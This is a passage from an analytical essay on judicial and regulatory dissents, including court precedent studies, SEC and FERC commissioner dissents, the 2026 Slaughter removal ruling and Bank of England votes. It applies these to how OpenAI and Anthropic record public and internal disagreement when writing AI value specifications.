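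A more moderate dissenter makes the majority opinion more moderate in the first of the two versions but more extreme in the second, where moderates put less effort into their dissents. In the first version, a justice may join an opinion they dislike because writing a dissent would take too much effort for the influence it would bring. In the second, the justice always dissents, but writes only a cursory opinion if their views are close to the majority's.

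England and Clark suggest that the first version fits the federal appeals courts, where a judge can do little to make a dissent influential, and the second fits the Supreme Court, whose opinions every lawyer has a reason to read. This could help explain why appeals judges suppress so many more of their disagreements than justices do. But appeals judges also have heavier workloads, which would produce the same pattern, and the model has not yet been tested directly against data. It also assumes that the justices care only about future rules and not about who wins the case. Most importantly, it assumes that later courts sometimes follow dissents, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

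### Whether dissents cause the change

A dissent can precede a change in the law without causing it, much as dissenting votes at some central banks predict changes in interest rates. On one view, the law changes because courts gain new members and politics shifts, and judges quote old dissents afterwards to make the change look more respectable.

The Legal Tender Cases fit that view well. In 1870 the Court ruled against the law that had made paper money legal tender during the Civil War, and Justice Samuel Miller dissented. Two new justices then joined the Court, and in 1871 it reversed itself. The new majority used much of Miller's reasoning without mentioning his dissent, though it did mention that the earlier Court had been short of members. Miller's argument was the same in both years, so the new votes must have made the difference.

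A court can reverse itself because sitting members change their minds, as well as because new members join. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court let public schools make children salute the flag despite religious objections, with only Justice Harlan Fiske Stone dissenting. It reversed itself in 1943, six votes to three. Two of the six were new, but three had voted the other way in 1940. The votes don't show what changed their minds. Stone's dissent may have persuaded them, but they had also seen mobs attack Jehovah's Witnesses, whose children refused to salute, and the press had heavily criticized the first ruling.

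*Casey* lies somewhere in between. Without Kennedy and Souter, O'Connor would not have had the votes. But new justices uncomfortable with *Roe* could have chosen among several replacements, and the one they joined had been in print for nine years and lower courts were already using it. It seems that the retirements made a change possible and the dissent shaped it.

Krishnakumar's history shows the risk of judging dissents by their fame. Two American dissents became famous because their side had won. Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), a case about bakers' working hours, is among the best known in American law. The Court rejected the *Lochner* doctrine in 1937, but its justices did not cite the dissent until about ten years later, mostly to warn one another against repeating the mistake. Harlan was the only dissenter in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed racial segregation.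 *Brown v. Board of Education* did not mention his opinion in 1954, and no justice cited it until 1961.

A dissent may influence judges before they cite it, since they can absorb an argument without naming its source. Before the late 1930s the Court was particularly reluctant to admit mistakes, which gave it a reason not to credit the people who had pointed them out.

The order was different for *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), which allowed the government to tap telephones without a warrant. Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent defended a general "right to be let alone". Justices cited it 11 times between 1945 and 1967, when the Court overruled *Olmstead*. Seven of those citations came in concurring or dissenting opinions rather than in opinions for the Court. Krishnakumar argues that this gradual borrowing made *Olmstead* easier to overturn, because the Court could say that later cases had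 already eroded it. This is better evidence for the influence of a written argument than anything in the history of *Lochner* or *Plessy*, although the justices who cited Brandeis may have agreed with him before they read the dissent.

Rosenthal and Yoon (2020), in *The Salience and Longevity of Judicial Precedent*, counted how often federal courts cited each of 7,225 Supreme Court decisions from 1946 onward over the 20 years after the decision. On average, closely divided decisions drew more citations than unanimous ones, though lower courts might cite divided decisions less if dissents weaken rulings. Once they adjusted for the subject, the year and the majority's author, the number of dissenters had no significant effect on citations.

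This is reassuring for anyone who fears that dissents drain a ruling of its authority, but it is weak evidence on whether dissents narrow the ruling, because a judge who wants to limit a precedent has to cite it, just as a judge who follows it does. Rosenthal and Yoon also counted dissenting votes without measuring the strength of the arguments, so a one-line dissent counted as much as O'Connor's.

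In *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) studied 558 precedents that lawyers had attacked in briefs to the Supreme Court between its 2005 and 2013 terms. The Court overruled 22 of them and departed from 154 in some way, for example by limiting them or declining to apply them to new facts.

Criticism from other courts was one of the strongest predictors of whether the Court would depart from a precedent. The estimated chance of a departure was 22% if no court had treated the precedent negatively in the previous year, and 90% at the highest level of criticism in the data. The chance also rose from 36% to 52% if lawyers had already asked the same Court to abandon the precedent.

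The number of dissents in the original case had no effect on the chance of a later departure from it, but that chance rose from 32% with no concurrences to 44% with three. Epstein and colleagues suggest that several concurrences are a sign of weak reasoning, since the judges who agreed on the result could not agree on the reasons for it.

The result for dissents is weaker evidence against the importance of written arguments than it first appears. O'Connor's dissent worked partly through lawyers who repeated its reasoning and lower courts that applied it. A statistical model that adjusts for attacks by lawyers and criticism by lower courts leaves out any influence a dissent had through them. It also can't distinguish a persuasive dissent from a forgettable one.

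The study also provides little support for the rival view, since the ideological distance between the Court that set a precedent and the Court that reconsidered it had no statistically significant effect. But that measure is crude because it compares only the middle justice of each Court. Lawyers also tend to attack precedents they think the current justices dislike, which would hide some of the effect of new members.

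Two of the factors that predicted departures, criticism from other courts and repeated attacks by lawyers, depend on people outside the Court who have reasons to keep an argument going. Lawyers repeat a dissent because their clients might win with it, and lower courts respond because they must decide the next case. Few AI panels have anything comparable. If nobody can bring a new case about the erotica rule, the two dissenters' opinion may go unread until the company rewrites the rule for its own reasons.

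## Dissents in regulatory agencies and standard-setting boards

Courts mostly settle disputes after the fact, while a body that writes a value specification makes general rules in advance. US regulatory commissions do both. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, writes rules for financial markets and hears cases against people accused of breaking them. Commissioners publish dissents from both kinds of decision, and some people who read those dissents have the power to act on them.

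Congress created the first modern regulatory commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887, and one of its members, William Morrison, dissented from an order that same year. Morrison and many other early commissioners were lawyers, and Jacobs (2017), in *Administrative Dissents*, suggests that they brought the practice from the courts. It is less clear why commissioners also attach dissents to new rules, since rulemaking resembles legislation and Congress does not attach dissents to statutes.

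### How a commission differs from a court

A typical commission has five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president also picks the chair, who controls the agenda. To make a rule, the commission publishes a proposal, collects public comments, votes, and issues the final rule with an explanation. Staff write the explanation, and no commissioner signs it as its author. A commissioner who disagrees writes and signs a separate statement, usually with help from personal staff, so a dissent is unusually good evidence of what that commissioner thinks.

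Judges usually see a colleague's dissent in draft and have time to answer it, but commissioners often don't. Under the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, commissioners must deliberate in public whenever enough of them are present to take action. On a commission that needs three members to act, at most two can deliberate privately. In *Regulatory Dissent and Judicial Review*, Roniger (2015) concludes that dissents are "after-the-fact records of conversations that never took place". This may be too pessimistic, since the commissioners' staff can still meet, and one former commissioner told Jacobs that the law was no serious obstacle, though other officials disagreed.

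Later commission majorities also need dissents less than later courts do. Courts are reluctant to abandon precedents, so O'Connor's *Akron* dissent was useful to justices who wanted a developed alternative to *Roe*. A commission can change a rule whenever it has good reasons, and a new president usually brings a new majority. In 2015 Ajit Pai, a Republican on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), dissented from its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. President Donald Trump made Pai chair in January 2017, and the commission repealed the rules that December. Pai's dissent had set out a case for repeal, but the repeal passed because the election had given Republicans a majority on the commission.

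Not all commissioners have a right to publish their dissents. The agencies that handle job discrimination and credit unions have not allowed separate opinions. Phillips explains in *Dissenting Commissioners* that at other agencies the majority may have some control over the text. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case with Google and YouTube by three votes to two, it released Rohit Chopra's dissent with passages blacked out and no explanation. One publication complained that the redactions hid how much Google had earned from advertising aimed at children. Phillips does not know who ordered the redactions but thinks the majority may have.

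A law requires the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, to publish any member's dissent "in full". A federal appeals court held that the commission's majority could not vote to silence the minority, but the court relied on that law, which covers no other agency.

### Four decades at two energy regulators

Jacobs collected the dissents and concurrences that commissioners had attached to about forty years of rulemaking documents at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity, natural gas, oil pipelines and dams. Jacobs also interviewed current and former officials.

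At FERC, the share of rulemaking documents with a separate statement rose from 0.28% in 1977–1985 to 6.7% in 2005–2014. The dissent rate across all its decisions changed less, averaging 1.44% until 1984, rising to about 4% between 1985 and 1995, and standing at about 3.25% in 2005–2014. Jacobs does not know why these rates moved, but suggests changes of chair, different kinds of cases and individual personalities as possible reasons.

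The nuclear commissioners published only 21 separate statements, in 19 rulemaking decisions, and none after 1993. Thirteen of the 21 were at least partly dissents. Commissioner James Asselstine wrote a third of the statements.

The nuclear commissioners kept disagreeing after 1993. The agency posts their votes online, along with their comments on drafts. In 2001 all four sitting commissioners commented on a draft rule for storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law required them to adopt another agency's safety standards, which they thought were stricter than public health required. Edward McGaffigan called the groundwater standard "nonsensical" because it limited radiation to less than people might get from living in a brick house or eating bananas, and he hoped the courts would strike it down. The commission included none of these comments in the published rule.

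Jacobs thinks the commission wanted to be open about its debates while reassuring a nervous public that every member supported the safety rules. But anyone looking for the comments has to follow a complicated series of links, and the agency does not sort the documents by rule or topic. A count of dissents in its final rules would badly understate how much its members disagree.

The table compares the procedures that Jacobs found at these two agencies and the FCC.

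| Commission | When colleagues see a dissent | Where the public finds it |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Usually after the vote, with no written procedure | At the end of the order |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Before the final text, in writing | Mostly in an online voting record |
| FCC | After the vote, by email, with later edits sent round | With the decision |

The nuclear commission's procedure gives a dissent the best chance of improving a rule, because the majority can still change the text. One insider told Jacobs that the FCC's final documents usually include the majority's suggestions but not the minority's, perhaps because everyone assumes the minority will vote no anyway.

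### Readers in Congress

Congress gives commissions their powers but has little time to watch how they use them. Jacobs argues that dissents help Congress with this oversight because they come from people who know the agency and often explain technical disputes in plain English. Congressional staff also follow the trade press, which reports on dissents.

In September 2008, CFTC staff recommended changes to the regulation of swap dealers, firms that trade certain derivatives privately with their customers. Commissioner Bart Chilton dissented from their report because it did not go far enough, and urged the commission to ask Congress for specific new powers. Later that month, Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill and said it provided the powers Chilton wanted. The bill died in committee, but a 2010 law gave regulators authority over such trades. Chilton's dissent probably mattered less to that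 law than the financial crisis, which was at its worst in the month he wrote.

Jacobs's other examples are weaker evidence that dissents alert legislators to problems. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the banks, cited a CFTC dissent when attacking a rule on bank collateral, and Senator Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, cited a Republican commissioner's FCC dissent when arguing against net neutrality. Both senators may have already held their views and cited the dissents for support. A dissent can still help in these debates, because a senator who quotes an expert regulator is harder to dismiss.

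### When courts require an answer

People who dislike a federal rule can challenge it in court. Judges must strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", such as one where the agency ignored an important part of the problem, but they are not supposed to choose the policy themselves. Many challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, whose judges have sometimes faulted a commission for failing to answer its own dissenters.

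In 2010 that court threw out part of a FERC rule on gas pipeline companies' financial reports because the majority had not directly responded to a dissent by Commissioner Jon Wellinghoff. The majority had to show that it had considered his argument, though it did not have to agree with it. Jacobs calls this approach "deliberation-forcing". A chair who knows that an unanswered dissent could get a rule thrown out has a reason to talk to the dissenter beforehand.

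Agency staff told Jacobs that, because of such rulings, they had begun giving commissioners more opportunity to circulate dissents and respond to them. This evidence comes only from interviews, but it suggests that replies to dissents matter more when someone outside the body can require them.

The approach has drawbacks. The D.C. Circuit excuses majorities from answering "frivolous" arguments but has not defined the word, so a cautious agency may answer every argument. This could considerably slow a commission with many long dissents. The approach also gives a commissioner who has lost the vote more reason to write a dissent.

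A court can also side with a dissenter and later be reversed. FERC set the price that electricity markets would pay large customers for cutting their use at busy times. Commissioner Philip Moeller wrote a long dissent, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, partly because FERC's majority had not properly engaged with his arguments. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2016 by six votes to two. In the meantime, the operator of New England's power grid had planned to postpone part of its program by at least a year. Jacobs thinks the D.C. Circuit would probably have been less sympathetic to the challengers without Moeller's dissent.

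### Two securities rules

The SEC has lost two well-known cases in which the judges mentioned its dissenting commissioners. The first was over a rule that required certain mutual funds to have an independent board chair. Two of the five commissioners dissented and proposed that funds instead tell investors whether the chair had a conflict of interest.

In 2005 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the SEC should have considered disclosure as an alternative. The judges reasoned that the idea was not obscure, because disclosure was a familiar tool for the agency and two of its own members had suggested it. According to an analysis that Roniger cites, the SEC's failure to consider it was one of two grounds for the decision.

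The SEC readopted the rule unchanged eight days later. Commissioner Paul Atkins dissented again, this time objecting to the process. The majority had hurried to vote before departures ended its majority, in a week when the chair and two other commissioners were abroad and the staff were moving offices. The court suspended the disputed provisions and struck them down in 2006, so they never took effect. In *The Impact of Agency Commissioners' Dissents*, Eugene Scalia (2022) calls Atkins a master at exposing such procedural faults. The public could have noticed the eight-day gap, but a commissioner was better placed to know how the agency normally worked and which steps it had skipped.

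The second rule, on "proxy access", would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Supporters hoped it would make boards more accountable, and opponents worried about the cost to companies. The SEC adopted it in 2010 over two dissents. The following year the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, ruling that the agency had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. The judges noted that the two dissenters had criticized the rule on "both theoretical and empirical grounds" and preferred different studies from those the SEC majority had relied on.

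Roniger thinks the court went too far in *Business Roundtable* and in effect handed victory to the side that had lost the vote. The objection is stronger here than in the mutual fund case, where the court asked the agency to consider an alternative but left it free to reject it with better reasons. In *Business Roundtable* the judges chose between conflicting studies, which comes closer to making the policy.

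Roniger also worries that a minority expecting help from the courts will be less willing to compromise, since it may gain more by writing a strong dissent than by bargaining for a slightly better rule. Judges and lawyers have encouraged this strategy. Two D.C. Circuit judges told a legal conference that challengers should not let a court overlook a well-reasoned dissent, and practitioners have advised one another to look for rules that provoked passionate dissents.

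Roniger's preferred remedy is to ban courts from relying on commissioners' dissents. A ban would be hard to enforce, because a judge could read the dissent, find the same argument in a public comment and cite that instead. It also wouldn't stop courts from choosing between studies.

### Whether the dissent or the weak rule loses the case

Scalia, who has litigated many challenges to regulations, calls dissents "potentially game-changing". A dissent can show that an issue was too important for the agency to ignore, draw attention to evidence in the file, or suggest a less burdensome alternative. It also makes judges less inclined to defer to the agency's expertise, because its experts disagree. These mechanisms are plausible, and Scalia knows what lawyers find useful, but he chose cases in which the rule lost.

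Neither Roniger nor Jacobs tests whether dissents make courts more likely to strike down rules, and no study seems to have separated the effect of dissents from the weakness of the rules. Simply comparing rules with and without dissents could mislead badly. Suppose judges never read dissents, and they strike down half of 50 weak rules and a tenth of 50 strong ones. If commissioners dissent from 60% of the weak rules and 20% of the strong ones, courts would strike down about 40% of the rules with dissents and 23% of those without, even though the dissents had no effect.

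| | Weak | Strong | Struck down | Share struck down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a dissent | 30 | 10 | 16 | 40% |
| Unanimous rules | 20 | 40 | 14 | 23% |

In this example, the dissents have no effect, but rules with a dissent still lose in court far more often because the dissenting commissioners and the judges noticed the same problems.

Something like this may have happened in a case about power lines. Congress let FERC step in if a state had "withheld approval for more than 1 year", and FERC's majority read this to cover states that had rejected a line outright. Commissioner Suedeen Kelly dissented, arguing that the words plainly did not mean that. In 2009 a federal appeals court agreed with Kelly's reading, but it mentioned the dissent only when recounting the case's history, so the judges might well have reached the same result without it.

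*Business Roundtable* is similarly hard to interpret, because the court also faulted the SEC for failing to respond to problems that public commenters had raised. The gas pipeline case is better evidence that dissents have an effect, since the court based its ruling on the agency's failure to answer Wellinghoff. Even there, a company could perhaps have raised the same argument in its comments.

Researchers could learn more by comparing rules that drew an objection from a commissioner with rules that drew the same objection only from the public. The comparison would still be imperfect because commissioners probably choose the best objections to raise.

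### Party lines

Commissioners belong to political parties, so their dissents may reflect politics more than the quality of a rule. According to research that Jacobs cites, party strongly predicted how 46 FCC commissioners voted between 1965 and 2006, even after controlling for the party of the president who appointed them.

Brown and Candeub (2010), in *Partisans & Partisan Commissions*, also studied the FCC but found that party mattered less. They examined more than 8,000 final orders from 1977 to 2003, most of them unanimous. Some commissioners dissented much more than others in the same party, and these individual differences explained dissent better than party did. A commissioner might dissent to please a sponsor in Congress, to impress a future employer, or out of contrariness. Partisanship fell in the early Reagan years and rose in the later 1980s and the 1990s.

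These results are compatible if party influences which side a commissioner takes and temperament influences how often the commissioner dissents. Jacobs points out that many of the 8,000 orders were routine, which would make the agency look more harmonious than it is on important questions.

Dissents do not follow party lines at every agency. Jacobs found that FERC's separate statements did not divide neatly by party. Its commissioners disagreed more about whether to set national or regional rules, how much to leave to the states, and whether to favor energy producers or consumers. At the nuclear regulator, one of the strongest supporters of continuing work on Yucca Mountain was a Democrat, and so was the chair who opposed it. But these data end around 2014, and US politics has become more partisan since.

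The usual defense of partisan dissent is that political opponents have the strongest motive to look for faults. This holds only if the dissenters are real opponents, and a president could in theory fill the other party's seats with sympathizers. *Partisan Balance with Bite* used campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. Jimmy Carter often chose moderate Republicans, and Ronald Reagan often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s, appointees from the other party were usually much further politically from the president who appointed them.

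This makes it more likely that someone on the commission wants to find mistakes, but the study did not measure whether the agencies made fewer mistakes. Motivated critics also raise more false alarms, like the habitual opponent in the earlier audit example.

A dissenter's motive matters more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone could check whether the SEC had considered disclosure as an alternative, whatever Atkins's politics. A prediction that proxy access would cost companies more than it gained them was much harder to check, so readers had more reason to ask whether the dissenters would have opposed almost any such rule.

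### The removals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, although the law allowed a president to fire commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to the ABA Journal, the firings were part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump also fired Democrats at agencies that deal with job discrimination, abuse at work and unsafe products.

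Members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Slaughter had a strong precedent in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits on removal after another FTC member was fired. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and an appeals court let the order stand, but the Supreme Court put the order on hold while it considered the case.

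On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire officials who use it, including those who write binding rules or bring enforcement cases. The dissenting justices answered that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

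The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now also fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026) said the decision allows the president to remove a commissioner "for policy reasons". A dissent is usually a disagreement about policy, so the president can now fire a commissioner for dissenting.

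The same day, the Court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, citing the Fed's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. Even so, Fed governors now have protection that most other commissioners have probably lost.

None of this shows that Trump fired Slaughter or Bedoya for a particular dissent. He removed people across many agencies, and their party seems to have mattered more than anything they had written. Azizi feared that governments would punish judges for their votes, which might lead a judge to keep quiet. Emptying the minority's seats prevents dissent more directly, because it leaves nobody from the other party to write one. The usual balance rule does not prevent this, because it limits how many members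 may come from one party but does not require the president to fill the remaining seats.

Publishing a dissent can also make the dissenter easier to target. Jacobs noted in 2017 that presidents could use dissents to learn which commissioners opposed their policies. At that time a president could act on this information mainly when choosing the next nominee, but a president who can fire commissioners at will can act on it immediately.

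Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the *Slaughter* majority, but as an appeals judge he had argued that a commission was safer than an agency with a single director. One reason he gave was that a commission was more likely to produce a dissent that would warn Congress and the public. That safeguard is much weaker if the president, whose policies the commission is carrying out, can dismiss the commissioner who would dissent.

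Congress could respond by requiring more than a simple majority for major decisions. If a five-seat commission needed four votes to act, firing both minority members would leave it unable to act. This rule would protect minority seats better than a right to publish dissents, but it would also let two members block any decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a commission might act slowly or not at all.

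For an AI company's panel, the closest equivalent to the president is a chief executive who can end a member's appointment. A promise to publish dissents would achieve little if the company could first remove the members likely to dissent.

### Accounting standards

Like commissions, accounting boards write rules for other organizations, but their members are supposed to be technical experts rather than party representatives. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board and its international counterpart both publish each standard with the names of any members who voted against it and their reasons, so accountants who apply the standard can also read the case against it.

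The best-known American example concerns stock options, which let employees buy company shares later at a fixed price. In 1993 the US board proposed that companies count options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies and many members of Congress objected. The board gave way, and its Statement No. 123 (1995) let companies disclose the cost in a note instead. Two of the seven members, Neel Foster and James Leisenring, dissented because they thought the cost should be counted as an expense. In 2004 the board revised the statement to require this.

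The dissenters got what they wanted in nine years, the same time O'Connor's test took to succeed, but their dissent probably had little to do with it. The majority had admitted in 1995 that it also thought recording the expense was better accounting, and that it had chosen the weaker rule to end a divisive argument. By 2004, the Enron and WorldCom scandals had changed the politics, many companies were recording the expense voluntarily, and the international board had already required it.

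Nobody appears to have counted how often accounting boards later adopt their dissenters' views, so the stock option case may be unusual. It does show that a majority can be candid about its own doubts, since the majority acknowledged in the 1995 statement that political pressure had shaped the result.

### Interest rate votes

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, and the Bank publishes how each of its nine members voted. Because the members vote on a number and meet again within weeks, researchers can check whether the committee later moves toward the minority's position.

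*Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) compared the average rate members voted for with the rate the committee chose. Suppose six members vote to keep the rate at 5% and three vote for 4.75%. The average vote is about 4.92%, or 0.08 percentage points below the chosen rate, which points toward a cut. The paper found that this gap helped predict the next changes in the rate. *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012) studied five countries, including the United Kingdom, and also found that votes contained information about later decisions.

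The votes could predict rate changes even if the dissenters persuaded no one. Central banks tend to move rates in several small steps in the same direction, so the members who want a cut first may be responding sooner to news that everyone will soon accept. A later cut also does not prove that the minority was right to want one earlier, since the economy may have weakened in between.

The direction of the minority's votes at the Bank is enough to help a family choosing a mortgage or a company planning a loan prepare for a change that the official decision does not mention. Users of an AI model might similarly benefit from knowing that two members of a panel wanted looser limits on erotica. Those votes would be a less reliable forecast than the Bank's, though, because a panel that revisits a rule once a year leaves much more time for its members and circumstances to change.

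## Disagreement in the writing of AI value documents

OpenAI and Anthropic follow much the same steps to write value specifications as an accounting board follows to write a standard, but neither company appears to have published a dissent from one of its specifications. People disagree at every step, and the public can find some of these disagreements much more easily than others.

### Who writes and approves the documents

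The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganization around five values: following what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

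Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text, and many more have commented. The company's account of the process does not name the people who approve the final version or explain what happens when they disagree.

Anthropic is more open about authorship. *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model. The January 2026 text names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by three colleagues, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also thank external reviewers, but not by name. The public cannot tell whether any reviewer advised against a passage that was kept.

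Carlsmith gave a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 and published it as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), with a note that the views were personal and not Anthropic's. An author who would have written a passage differently could use a talk like this to say so, if their employer tolerates it.

The constitution discusses one major alternative that Anthropic rejected, which was to give Claude no values of its own and train it only to conform to someone else's directives. Askell and colleagues worry that if such a model ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethics to fall back on. A critic in the LessWrong comments on *Claude's new constitution* disagreed, arguing that if a model has complicated goals, its developers can no longer treat a failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign.

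Readers can find both arguments, but the document includes only the winning side's. They can't tell whether anyone who helped write it agreed with the critic. A dissent by one of its writers would be more informative than a forum comment, because that writer would have seen the drafts and heard the replies.

### What OpenAI did with 1,000 opinions

Each participant in OpenAI's 2025 consultation ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI turned the differences between their rankings and the Spec's into proposed changes.

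It tried two ways of doing this. In one, a model read the disagreements, proposed amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have read the answers of a much larger group.

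OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the consultation, lists what became of three proposals.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
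| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

This is a fairly good record of disagreement between the public and the company. OpenAI told participants which requests it had turned down and why, and some of its reasons were ones the participants had not considered. For example, someone ranking four answers about an election has no reason to think about what happens when a million people request personalized propaganda.

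The record also lets outsiders check later decisions against the reasons given for earlier ones. OpenAI deferred erotica on August 27, 2025, but Altman announced adult mode in mid-October and told critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). OpenAI had given missing research as its reason for waiting, so a reader could ask whether seven weeks had been enough to do it. In a dissent, someone on the internal review might have stated what that research needed to find.

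OpenAI worked only on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. The 80% agreement with the Spec is an average and could describe very different crowds. Everyone might have agreed with the Spec on four out of five comparisons, or four-fifths of participants might have agreed with it every time and the other fifth never, which would mean that the Spec does not serve that minority at all.

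The choice of questions matters too. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies can keep contentious subjects off the agenda, and that an emphasis on consensus can hide that somebody was left out. OpenAI chose the prompts for its participants. These covered politics and sex, both contentious subjects, but participants could not raise questions of their own, such as whether the company should be making these decisions.

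### How conflicting criteria drop out

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to the participants' disagreements and released a dataset of what the same participants had wanted from a good answer (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues 2026, *CoVal*). For each prompt, participants rated six prewritten criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

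The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that contradict each other. CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt, selected for high average ratings and compatibility with each other. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full list includes instructions for the model to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral tone without scolding. The core list omits both. Its instructions are to warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage men-only advertising. A reader of the core list would not learn that people had disagreed about whether the model should object on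 moral grounds.

Even the full version loses some disagreement when researchers use it to score an answer. Each criterion that the answer satisfies contributes

*m* × *n*^(1/4)

where *m* is the criterion's average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. If eight people rate a criterion 9 and another eight rate it −9, the average is zero and the criterion counts for nothing, exactly as if nobody had cared. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. So does one that a single participant wrote and rated 10, because no other participant saw it. The formula can therefore erase a fierce dispute and still give one person's idea as much weight as a moderately popular one.

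Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted how people would rank new answers. When two answers had different scores, the typical person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version 76%, so dropping the conflicting criteria seems to have lost little. But the combined ranking is an average, so this test can't show what the minority lost.

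CoVal's advantage is that its full version is public, so a researcher who suspects that the core list left out someone's views can check. None of the discussion among OpenAI's own staff is available in the same way.

### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Anthropic's first published constitution, in 2023, drew on sources such as the UN's human rights declaration. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that the company chose such principles because they "enjoy broad agreement". Later that year, Anthropic sought public input in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote.

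Polis measures *group-aware consensus*. Roughly, it multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. The table uses invented numbers for a group of 800 people and a group of 200.

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.29 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | 30% | 95% | 43% | 0.29 |

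A simple vote would rank A first, but group-aware consensus ranks B first because both groups can accept it. The measure protects the small group from the large group's favorite rule, but the small group's own favorite, C, also scores badly.

In the experiment, the statements that failed to win public agreement included one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and another putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The rest went into a constitution, which therefore had no publicly agreed position on liberty and the common good. Anthropic trained a small model on this constitution. It was about as capable as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test.

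A model still has to respond when a user asks about a case where liberty and the common good conflict. If the document leaves out a disputed principle, the model answers from whatever else it has learned. With a minority report, the company would at least know that it had left a gap and what each side would have put there.

More recent exercises at Anthropic have reached more people but asked broader questions. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes how the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. The users didn't vote on any clause of the constitution, so there was no decision for anyone to dissent from.

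### Drafting and revision

OpenAI says "real consensus is often possible" among the people who write the Model Spec, especially when they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Two people who argue about whether a model should be "respectful" may find that they agree about every example, or differ over only one.

The claim of consensus among OpenAI's staff is harder to evaluate. John Marshall's Supreme Court looked unanimous too, and members of the Federal Reserve's committee disagreed in discussion far more often than their votes showed. OpenAI's staff also work for the company whose document they are approving. They may agree, but an outsider would see much the same thing if they had merely stopped arguing.

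OpenAI also wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The Spec does this with examples, usually difficult prompts with one answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples are too easy because several principles would lead to the same answer. Dissents could supply harder ones. If two panel members think a rule gives the wrong result for a novelist revising a love scene, they have found a hard example, and the majority has to decide how the model should handle it.

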